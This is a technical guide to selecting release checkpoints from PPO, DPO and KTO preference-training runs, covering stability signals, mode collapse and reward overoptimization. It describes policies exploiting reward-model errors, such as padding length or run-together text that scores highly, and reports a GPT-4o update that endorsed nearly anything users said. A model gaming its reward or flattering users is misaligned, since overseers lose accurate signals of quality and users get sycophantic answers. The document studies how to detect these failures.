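# Choosing which checkpoint to release from PPO, DPO and KTO alignment runs

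## Preference-based training and the checkpoints it leaves

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) saved at one step of training. Checkpoint selection means choosing one checkpoint from a training run. Developers face this choice throughout machine learning, but it is harder than usual when they train a language model on human preferences, because the training objective is only a proxy for the quality people want.

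Three common methods of preference training are Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). All three usually start from the same kind of model and train it to give responses that people like. But a "reward" in a PPO log is a different quantity from a "reward" in a DPO log, and most mistakes in reading the curves come from confusing the two.

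### From example answers to a reward model

A newly pretrained language model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers first train it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Developers then continue training one copy of the SFT model as the policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which assigns a probability to each response $y$ given a prompt $x$. They keep another copy frozen as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

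Good example answers are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to compare two answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues noted in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A preference pair consists of a prompt, the response a person preferred ($y_w$) and the one they rejected ($y_l$). The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

To turn pairs into scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score $r$ and the chance of winning a comparison depends on the gap between two scores:

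$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward model is a language model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Developers train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. The gap between two responses' scores gives the predicted chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scored one, which is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1 and 95% for a gap of 3. The loss depends only on the gap, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a score of 2.5 under one reward model has no fixed relation to 2.5 under another. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

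Reward models, whose scores serve as a proxy reward, are also wrong fairly often. In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model predicted the preferences of labelers whose data was left out of training 69.6% of the time, while the training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an earlier OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts. They measured validation accuracy of 62.8% for a reward model with 1 billion parameters and 68.9% for one with 6.9 billion. Their validation set included many kinds of response that the training set lacked.

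### PPO

In the PPO route, developers train the policy to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where the KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy itself writes, of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. It is zero when the two models agree and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: at 10 nats, the policy gives its own responses about 22,000 times the probability that the reference model gives them, on a geometric average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it works against mode collapse, in which the policy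 shrinks to a few near-identical responses.

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. One round of PPO on a language model runs as follows, with the settings Huang and colleagues used.

1. The current policy writes a response to each of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished response once, at the token that marks its end (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each token also carries its own share of the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.05$. In one logged response the final score was 4.50 and every other entry was a penalty term. A response with no end marker gets a flat −1.
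3. A value model, which starts as a copy of the reward model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The surprise at token $t$ is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reward at that token and $s_t$ is the text so far. The advantage $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$ adds up the surprises from there on, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. A positive advantage means that the response went better than the value model predicted.
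4. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the others, by maximising the average of $\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$. Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

The clipping in step 4 limits how much any one batch can change the policy. The objective gives no further reward for making a good token more probable once its probability has risen by 20%, or for making a bad token less probable once its probability has fallen by 20%. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the same objective without clipping or penalty averaged −0.39.

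Huang and colleagues trained on a million responses in total, making four passes over each batch before sampling a new one. This took roughly 1,950 rounds, and the policy could be saved as a checkpoint after any of them.

### DPO and KTO

DPO drops both the sampling and the separate reward model. The derivation starts from the objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

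The ideal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of reach in practice. Solving for the reward instead gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. With the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$, what is left of the reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. Its name is the implicit reward, or $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for short. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in the place of the learned score:

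$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Rafailov and colleagues point out that the best policy for this implicit reward is $\pi_\theta$ itself. This makes the method efficient, but it also means that every DPO checkpoint is optimal under its own implicit reward, however poor its responses are, so this optimality doesn't help in choosing a checkpoint.

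KTO does away with pairs. Each training example is a prompt, a single response and a mark of desirable or undesirable, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* (TRL is the company's open-source training library) represents as a true-or-false label. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, modelled the loss on Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses around a reference point:

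$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the log-probability ratio $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, and $z_0$ is an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to desirable and undesirable examples, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to $y$. When only preference data are available, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable example.

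### What the logs call "reward"

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* page lists the reward model's mean score on the policy's own samples, before and after the KL penalty. The *DPO Trainer* page lists the average implicit reward of the preferred responses, that of the rejected responses, the margin between them, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. DPO computes these without a reward model. KTO's equivalent of the implicit reward is $r_\theta$, which the KTO paper defines without the factor $\beta$.

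| Method | What "reward" is | Which responses it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | The reward model's score, with or without the KL penalty | Fresh samples from the current policy |
| Offline DPO | Beta times the log-probability ratio of policy to reference model | Stored preferred and rejected responses |
| Offline KTO | The log-probability ratio of policy to reference model, sometimes times beta | Stored responses marked desirable or undesirable |

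In an offline run, the responses come from a fixed dataset. If a DPO policy gives a stored response $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the probability that the reference model gives it, and $\beta = 0.1$, the logged reward is 0.2. Calculating that number does not involve generating or grading any new text. A PPO reward curve moves because the policy writes different responses. The curve from an offline DPO or KTO run tracks only the probability the policy assigns to the stored responses, so it carries no direct information about what the checkpoint would write when prompted.

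### Why there is a choice to make

Training programs save checkpoints at intervals that the developer sets. *PragReST* (2026), a project on pragmatic language understanding, saved one at every optimiser step. Quality does not necessarily rise steadily during training, so the last checkpoint, though the obvious choice, may not be the best one to release.

In preference training, the clearest evidence that the final checkpoint can be worse than an earlier one comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They tested DPO and two closely related methods, IPO and SLiC, at several points within a single pass over the data. When the KL constraint was loose, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best in the first quarter of the pass, as judged by GPT-4, and then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing.

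Supervised runs have the same problem. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that compresses context for coding agents. Its developers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and compared the last five. The final checkpoint, at step 2,538, overlapped most with the teacher model's text, and step 2,200 was marginally best on the aggregate metrics. They released step 2,000, the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads.

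*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, notes that most papers in that area omit the rule used to select checkpoints. Using peak checkpoints instead of one fixed step for all methods raised the baseline methods' aggregate score by 1.98 points and the new method's by 1.71.

Developers usually choose a checkpoint using three signals, which differ considerably in the compute they need. Two of these are training stability and the reward curve. Tracking stability (the KL divergence, the entropy of the policy's output and the size of the gradients) takes almost no extra compute because the training program already records these numbers. The reward curve is also a by-product of training. In PPO, it comes from a training process that already keeps three or four models in GPU memory and samples constantly. For DPO and KTO,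 computing a reward on held-out data takes one pass of the policy and the reference model over stored responses, without generating new text.

The third signal is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (usually another language model) prefers the checkpoint's response to that of a fixed baseline. It is the only one of the three signals that always involves both new text and a judge that took no part in training. It also takes the most work, since evaluating twenty checkpoints on 500 prompts requires 10,000 new responses and at least 10,000 judgements.

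Because validation takes substantial resources, researchers have tried to select checkpoints without it. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes averaging the logged training rewards over the samples on which the model was most uncertain. It reports that this matches or beats selection on validation data. The method needs a reward for each sample, which PPO provides but offline DPO does not.

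### Selection set and test set

Developers compare checkpoints on a selection set, which is a collection of held-out prompts. They use a separate test set only after choosing a checkpoint, to report how good it is. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) follows this usual order. It compared the starting model and five later checkpoints on a development set named Dev-150, chose step 100 of 125, and only then ran the final evaluation on Final-945, a separate set.

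If the same evaluation items are used both to choose a checkpoint and to report its gain, the reported gain is likely to be too large. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this overestimate across 75 SFT runs and 200 ways of splitting the evaluation items in half. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other.

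Both sets have to be separate from the training data, which takes more care than a random shuffle. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by user, so that nobody with prompts in the training set also supplied validation or test prompts. *PragReST* (2026) generated a fresh pool of questions, removed any that also appeared in the training data, and graded every checkpoint of a model on the same rows.

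Scoring checkpoints on held-out prompts does not give an independent measure if the score is the training objective or close to it. *PragReST* trains with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, and selects checkpoints by their training reward on new questions. In preference optimisation, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) sets aside 25% of each data source and picks the checkpoint that has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one in the largest share of held-out pairs, which is close to what the training loss rewards. Either procedure can detect a policy that has memorised its training prompts, but neither can detect a reward that favours the wrong responses, because that reward will favour them on new prompts as well.

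## Stability signals that rule checkpoints out

Training stability takes the least work to measure of the three signals, but it is only useful for ruling out broken checkpoints. Stability measurements don't compare the quality of responses, so ranking the remaining checkpoints requires other evidence. For example, if two checkpoints have entropies of 0.4 and 0.5 and both write varied, coherent text, the difference in entropy is no reason to prefer either.

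A checkpoint can also look stable and still be bad, so a smooth loss curve is a poor reason to keep it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes ordinary PPO runs in which the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but human and GPT-4 evaluations did not show a matching improvement in behaviour. KL divergence, average response length and perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable, were more informative. The collapsed model wrote uniformly longer responses with lower perplexity.

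### What to watch

| Signal | Healthy curve | Failing curve | What happens to the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | Rises gradually, then levels off | Jumps, or climbs without limit | Odd text that the reference model would almost never write |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | Falls slowly and stays well above zero | Slides towards zero | Nearly the same response every time |
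| Reward spread (standard deviation of the scores) | Stays wide while the mean rises | Drops sharply | A few high-scoring responses, over and over |
| Response length | Shifts moderately, with lengths still varied | Keeps climbing, shrinks, or settles on one value | Padding, very short answers or a fixed template |
| Value loss (PPO only) | Falls early and stays low | Jumps or keeps rising | No direct effect, but later updates become less reliable |
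| Gradient norm (the size of each update's gradient) | Fluctuates within a steady band | Spikes, or drops almost to zero | Sudden damage after a spike, no further learning near zero |
| Repeated text | Rare | Looping phrases or duplicate responses become common | Nonsense loops or identical answers |

Most of these patterns appear in two practical guides. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) is a blog post that covers DPO, PPO and GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) draws on GRPO runs with automatically checked answers, trained on one or a few GPUs. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL passes roughly 0.5, but calls these limits starting points that developers should replace with their own measurements. Von Csefalvay's limits are also rules of thumb, and he reports no experiments to support them.

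The right KL limit depends on whether the divergence is measured per token or per response. Huang and colleagues sum it over all the tokens of a response, and their responses have at most 53 tokens. Two of their PPO runs went wrong with totals of about 50 and 85 nats, which is at least 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token. A limit of 0.5 nats per token would have ruled out both. The same limit on the total would be extremely strict, because 0.5 nats corresponds to a factor of only about 1.6 in the probability of a whole response.

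Entropy is $-\sum p \log p$ over the possible next tokens, averaged over the positions in a response. It is zero when the policy is certain of every token. In Verma's typical collapse, it falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 between steps 20 and 50. Normal levels differ between models and tasks, so it is more useful to compare a checkpoint's entropy with that of early checkpoints from the same run. For example, *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fall to 0.69 as a crash, although 0.69 would not be a concern in Verma's runs.

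When the reward spread is narrow, the policy may be writing the same response every time, or it may be writing different responses that all get the same score. The second case is common when answers are checked automatically, because all correct solutions score 1 however much they differ. Verma attributes this case to prompts that have become too easy or are still too hard. Developers can tell the two cases apart by counting the distinct responses to each prompt, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends.

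A checkpoint shouldn't be ruled out just because its responses are longer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tested PPO with strong measures to limit length, including a higher KL coefficient and a penalty on long responses. Responses still always became longer than the SFT model's, and penalising length often stopped the reward from rising. Length that keeps growing after accuracy has stopped improving is a better warning sign. Von Csefalvay also recommends investigating when more than 20% of responses hit the maximum length, or when average length moves more than 30% from the SFT model's. He treats shrinking variance in length as a sign of mode collapse, even if the average holds steady.

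Repetition needs the least interpretation because anyone can see it by reading a few dozen samples. Verma describes a common form in which the text starts to loop, typically between steps 50 and 150, while KL grows and the reward stays flat or rises. The cause is usually a reward for surface features such as length or keywords, combined with a KL penalty too weak to keep the policy near normal text.

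The value loss is the weakest of these tests. It measures how far the value model's predictions are from the rewards that follow. Bad predictions produce bad advantages, which cause PPO to raise and lower the probabilities of the wrong tokens. But the value model is not part of the release, and a jump in its loss may mean only that the policy has started writing something new, so a jump is a reason to inspect the responses from nearby checkpoints. Verma's GRPO runs have no value model, and von Csefalvay does not include value loss among his four instruments for preference training.

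In offline DPO and KTO runs, developers have to generate a batch of responses from each saved checkpoint to measure length, repetition or reward spread.

### Collapsed runs can look calm

The curves often settle again after a collapse. *Deep Research as Rubric* documents one case in a GRPO run that continued from a damaged policy. Entropy crashed at step 4. At step 20, one very large update pushed the policy far from the reference model. From step 21 to step 70, the loss was exactly zero and the gradient norm was about 0.003, down from about 0.15 before the crash.

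This follows from how GRPO computes advantages. It samples a group of responses to each prompt (four in this run), subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. When the four responses are nearly identical, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no learning signal. The KL penalty still applied and slowly pulled the policy back towards the reference model, so the KL term fell from 0.74 to 0.055. Someone who looked only at step 70 would see low KL, a tiny gradient and zero loss, and might think the run had converged.

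A recovery in entropy can also be misleading. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied GRPO-trained agents that received extra reward for predictions, and many of them collapsed. Their entropy later rose to between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, but their behaviour did not recover. One policy trained for 120 more steps without improvement. Fading out the extra reward did not help. Changing how training normalised rewards did not help either, and left eleven checkpoints in a row at 0%.

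Developers therefore have to read the curves from the start of the run, not just the readings at a single checkpoint. If they find a collapse, they should suspect every later checkpoint, even if its numbers look normal. The evidence that collapse is permanent comes from one type of agent and reward, so a later checkpoint from a PPO run might still be usable, but its responses would need a fresh check first.

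### Two selection rules based on mode collapse

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse is a natural result of maximising average reward. If one response scores highest, a policy that always gives it earns the highest average. The KL penalty counteracts this, but its effect weakens as $\beta$ gets smaller. Under the ideal policy of the previous section, with the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by $e^{1/\beta} = e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

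Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, based two checkpoint selection rules on signs of collapse. They were studying whether to compress a model before or after preference training, and needed one checkpoint from each run. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have favoured policies that repeat a few sentences.

The experiments trained two small SmolLM2 models, with 135 million and 360 million parameters. Every response continued the same one-word prompt, "The". The reward came from another 135-million-parameter model and was higher for sentences to which that model assigned a higher probability. The policies collapsed even though the PPO runs also discouraged extreme scores by reflecting any reward above 8.46 back below that line, so that a 9 counted as about 7.9.

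**The PPO rule** is to take a checkpoint with a high mean reward from before the reward's standard deviation falls sharply. In Cha and Cho's runs, the standard deviation first rose with the mean, as the policy found a variety of better sentences. Then it dropped, while the mean could keep rising to its maximum. They found that the policy began to repeat the same few high-scoring sentences when the standard deviation dropped.

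A simple example shows why the curve has this shape. Suppose a policy writes only two sentences, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 8. When 5% of its responses are the better sentence, the mean reward is 4.2 and the standard deviation is 0.87. At 50%, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation peaks at 2. At 99%, the mean is 7.96, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.4. The mean reward rises throughout, even though the policy ends up writing the same sentence almost every time.

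For **on-policy DPO**, where the preference pairs come from the current policy, the rule is to take the checkpoint with the largest reward margin. At each of 2,000 iterations, the policy wrote 128 responses, the scoring model labelled the better one in each of 64 pairs, and the policy trained on those pairs. The implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses both rose, but the preferred ones rose faster, so the margin between them widened. Later the margin fell sharply, as did the accuracy on newly generated pairs.

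Mode collapse also explains this drop. If the policy writes the same response twice, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are identical, so their implicit rewards are equal and the margin is zero. As the policy gets closer to a single response, more of its pairs have a margin near zero, and there is less to learn from them. Offline DPO uses the same stored pairs throughout, so collapse does not shrink its margin in this way, and the rule does not apply.

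Both rules take little compute and the mechanism behind them is convincing, but the evidence is narrow. The models were very small, and the reward was an oracle, meaning it defined the target exactly and had none of the errors of a reward model trained on human preferences. Cha and Cho list both limits. They also used the rules only as a tool for their distillation experiment and did not test them against other ways of choosing a checkpoint.

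The use of a single prompt matters most for PPO. With one prompt, all the variation in reward comes from differences between responses. A normal run has thousands of prompts, and some attract higher scores than others whatever the response, so a policy with one stock answer per prompt could still show a wide overall spread. To apply the rule to such a run, developers would need to sample several responses to each prompt and measure the spread within each prompt. GRPO does this during training, but the PPO setup of Huang and colleagues samples only one response per prompt in each round.

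The PPO rule also has no numerical cut-off. Cha and Cho marked the chosen checkpoint on a plot, and two people could read "high" and "sharply" differently. The DPO rule is more definite because a curve has one highest point, but noise can move that point between neighbouring checkpoints.

### Setting the threshold before seeing the scores

In *Turbo Harness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a stability signal priority over a validation score. They used GRPO, with a reward from automatic tests, to train a 9-billion-parameter model that rewrites the software around a coding agent to suit each task. They then compared checkpoints by the share of 99 real software bugs in the validation set that the agent fixed.

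When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the coding, the step 60 checkpoint scored best, at 52.5%, but its entropy had fallen to 0.066, compared with roughly 0.45 to 0.59 at steps 10 to 50. Zhang and colleagues excluded it and chose step 10, the next best at 49.5%. The difference is three issues out of 99 in a single evaluation run, well within the noise, so excluding step 60 sacrificed little performance.

It is unclear whether Zhang and colleagues fixed this rule in advance. They describe the exclusion as part of their selection rule, but they state no threshold and do not report setting one before they saw the scores. The exact number hardly matters here, since any cut-off between 0.07 and 0.44 would have removed only step 60. The decision to use an entropy test at all mattered more. They describe one for only this benchmark out of seven. On the others, they selected by validation score alone, took the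 final checkpoint, or used the step at which training stopped.

This matters because a developer who has already seen the scores can usually find some measurement that disqualifies an unwelcome checkpoint. There is little sign of that here, because excluding step 60 meant choosing a checkpoint with a lower validation score. But the experiment doesn't show that the exclusion helped either. The chosen checkpoint led to a 59.3% success rate on the 150 test issues, and there is no test result for step 60 to compare it with. Low entropy may do little harm in a model that needs only one working edit per task, but it is more worrying in a chat model, whose users ask open-ended questions and notice when the answers sound alike.

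*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* set the thresholds of an early-warning rule on four collapsed runs, then applied the rule unchanged to other runs. The rule flags a run when entropy has declined, the prediction score is at least 0.95, and the length is at least 95% of its limit. It flagged all three new collapses caused by the extra reward, 73, 53 and 13 steps before they happened, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs.

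That is better evidence than Verma's estimate of 30 to 100 steps of warning, which comes from his experience of failed runs. But three collapses are a very small sample, and a rule that catches only 37% of collapses would catch all three about 5% of the time. Ordinary preference runs also have no counterpart to the prediction score. The procedure is still worth copying. Developers can write down limits for entropy, length and KL, relative to the run's early checkpoints, before they compute any validation scores.

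### Variation between seeds

One stable run does not show that its training recipe is stable. In 2024, Huang and colleagues trained each of their PPO models four times, changing only the random seed. Two of the four runs of the 1-billion-parameter model went wrong, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85.

Two checkpoints reached a higher total reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The summaries were missing the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Ranking by reward alone would have put these two checkpoints first, but checking the KL curve or glancing at the samples would have ruled them out.

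Someone who had trained this model only once would have had an even chance of getting a healthy run and concluding that the settings were safe. A few repeats can still miss the problem. If a recipe fails one time in four, four runs will all succeed 32% of the time. Many studies use fewer than four runs. Cha and Cho averaged over three seeds, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure variation between training seeds.

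Even within a single run, a smooth start does not guarantee stability. Verma describes runs that train normally for about 80 steps and then collapse suddenly because the learning rate stays at its peak while entropy falls. The release decision depends on the state of the particular checkpoint, so a healthy one remains usable even if the same settings would fail with another seed. But a developer who retrains with new data, or only a new seed, has to run all the exclusion tests again.

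## Rising reward in PPO runs

After the broken checkpoints from a PPO run are removed, reward alone is not enough to rank the rest. A rising reward curve shows that the optimiser works, because the policy's responses now score higher under the reward model than its earlier ones did, while a flat curve usually means that something in the setup is wrong. But training favours whatever raises the score, including the reward model's mistakes, so a higher reward does not show that the responses are better, even on held-out prompts.

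*Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which includes PPO with a reward model) describes an update to OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI shipped the update on 25 April 2025 and rolled it back on 28 April because the model endorsed nearly anything a user said. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics. Part of its reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and during training that part overpowered the main rewards.

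### An experiment with a known answer

Asking people to compare responses from dozens of checkpoints is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the response it scored higher was always marked as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of the pairs and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

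The proxy reward kept rising. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, and one formula fitted it well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R(d)$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient $a$ sets how much quality improves as the policy moves away from where it started, and $b$ sets how quickly further drift eats into the improvement. To find the peak, take the derivative and set it to zero:

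$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log d^* = \frac{a}{b} - 1$$

Putting this back into the formula gives a gold reward of $R(d^*) = b\,d^*$. With the illustrative values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, $\log d^*$ is 1.5, so $d^*$ is about 4.5, the KL divergence is about 20 nats and the gold reward is about 1.8. Small changes in $b$ move the peak a long way:

| $b$ (with $a = 1$) | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone (nats) |
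|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 55 |

The formula also shows how much gain is lost by stopping before or after the peak. A policy at $c$ times the best distance keeps a fraction $c(1 - \log c)$ of the maximum gain, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. Stopping at half the best KL keeps 95% of the gain, stopping at twice the best KL keeps 92%, stopping at four times keeps 61%, and stopping at about 7.4 times keeps none. In runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the best checkpoint in such a run is at step 1,000, the formula predicts that the policy will return to its starting quality around step 2,700.

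These figures are only as accurate as the formula, which Gao and colleagues chose by trying several on their own results. It probably fails for very small $d$, where its slope becomes infinite. They tested it by fitting it to the low-KL part of finished runs and extrapolating to the rest. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Their formula for this method, $d(a - bd)$, passed a harder test, because they chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats) and it then predicted new results up to $n = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

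The true reward does not always have a single smooth peak either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used best-of-n sampling, describes cases where the true reward fell from the start, and others where it dipped or stayed flat as $n$ grew and then suddenly rose.

### Why quality peaks while the score climbs

Gao and colleagues think two effects are at work. The milder one is noise in the proxy score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and error are both normally distributed, then choosing responses with high proxy scores favours both high gold scores and high errors, in proportion to their variances. For example, if the error has a third of the variance of the gold score, each extra point of proxy score corresponds on average to three quarters of a point of gold score.

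Noise of this kind makes the gold reward lag behind the proxy but would never make it fall. The gold reward falls only if the reward model incorrectly scores text unlike its training data. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the training comparisons. The reward model learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy keeps adding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen policies produce very long answers in other experiments with the same setup. They attribute most of the $b$ term to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text.

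### Why the training log cannot locate the peak

A practitioner can't read $a$ and $b$ from the log, because both describe the gold reward and the log contains only the proxy. The shape of the proxy curve doesn't help either. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory fit for it, and at high KL it seemed to grow roughly in proportion to $d$, even where the gold reward was already falling. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that even together, the reward and KL curves don't indicate when quality is getting worse.

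Borrowing coefficients from a published experiment is also risky. As the table above shows, a developer who assumes $b$ is 0.4 when it is actually 0.5 would aim for 20 nats when the peak is at 7. A developer who collects enough human or judge comparisons to fit the coefficients already has a direct measure of quality at those checkpoints, so the formula does little more than smooth the noise.

A second reward model can substitute for the gold score and takes fewer resources. According to Lambert, Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, ran reinforcement learning against one and scored the policy with both. A gap between the two scores suggests that the policy may be exploiting errors in the model it was trained against. Agreement doesn't rule this out, since two models trained on the same kind of data can share errors.

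If an outside evaluation is available during the run, a simple rule is to stop when its score has fallen twice in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule in a simulator of a shared training cluster. The rule caught 99% of the overoptimised runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones, while stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the overoptimised runs. But the simulated curves were either healthy or had one peak followed by a decline, which is the pattern the rule is designed to detect. Real evaluation scores may dip and recover, so this is weak evidence about actual PPO runs.

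### KL as a stopping measure

Within one setup, KL divergence works reasonably well as a stopping measure. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, though two sizes are limited evidence. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training.

A KL limit set for one method does not carry over to another. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar change in reward, about ten times as much by Lambert's estimate. KL includes every change in the policy's probabilities, even changes unrelated to quality. A policy's wording can change a lot without its answers getting better or worse, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour considerably.

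Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a measure of drift meant to be more specific. They train a reward model whose internal representation keeps only information relevant to preferences. In that representation, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the SFT model's responses. They measure the share of a checkpoint's responses that are statistical outliers, for example at $p < 0.01$, and suggest using it to trigger early stopping. The measure requires their type of reward model, so a developer can't apply it to an existing PPO log.

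### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models allow more training before quality falls. In the PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ constant across all proxy reward model sizes, while $b$ fell smoothly as the models grew. In the peak formula, a smaller $b$ gives a later and higher peak, so a developer who switches to a larger reward model should not keep the old KL limit.

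With more than about 2,000 comparisons, adding preference data also improved gold scores and reduced overoptimization, although $a$ and $b$ did not follow a clean trend. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data raised the gold score substantially, whereas going over the same data four times did not change it.

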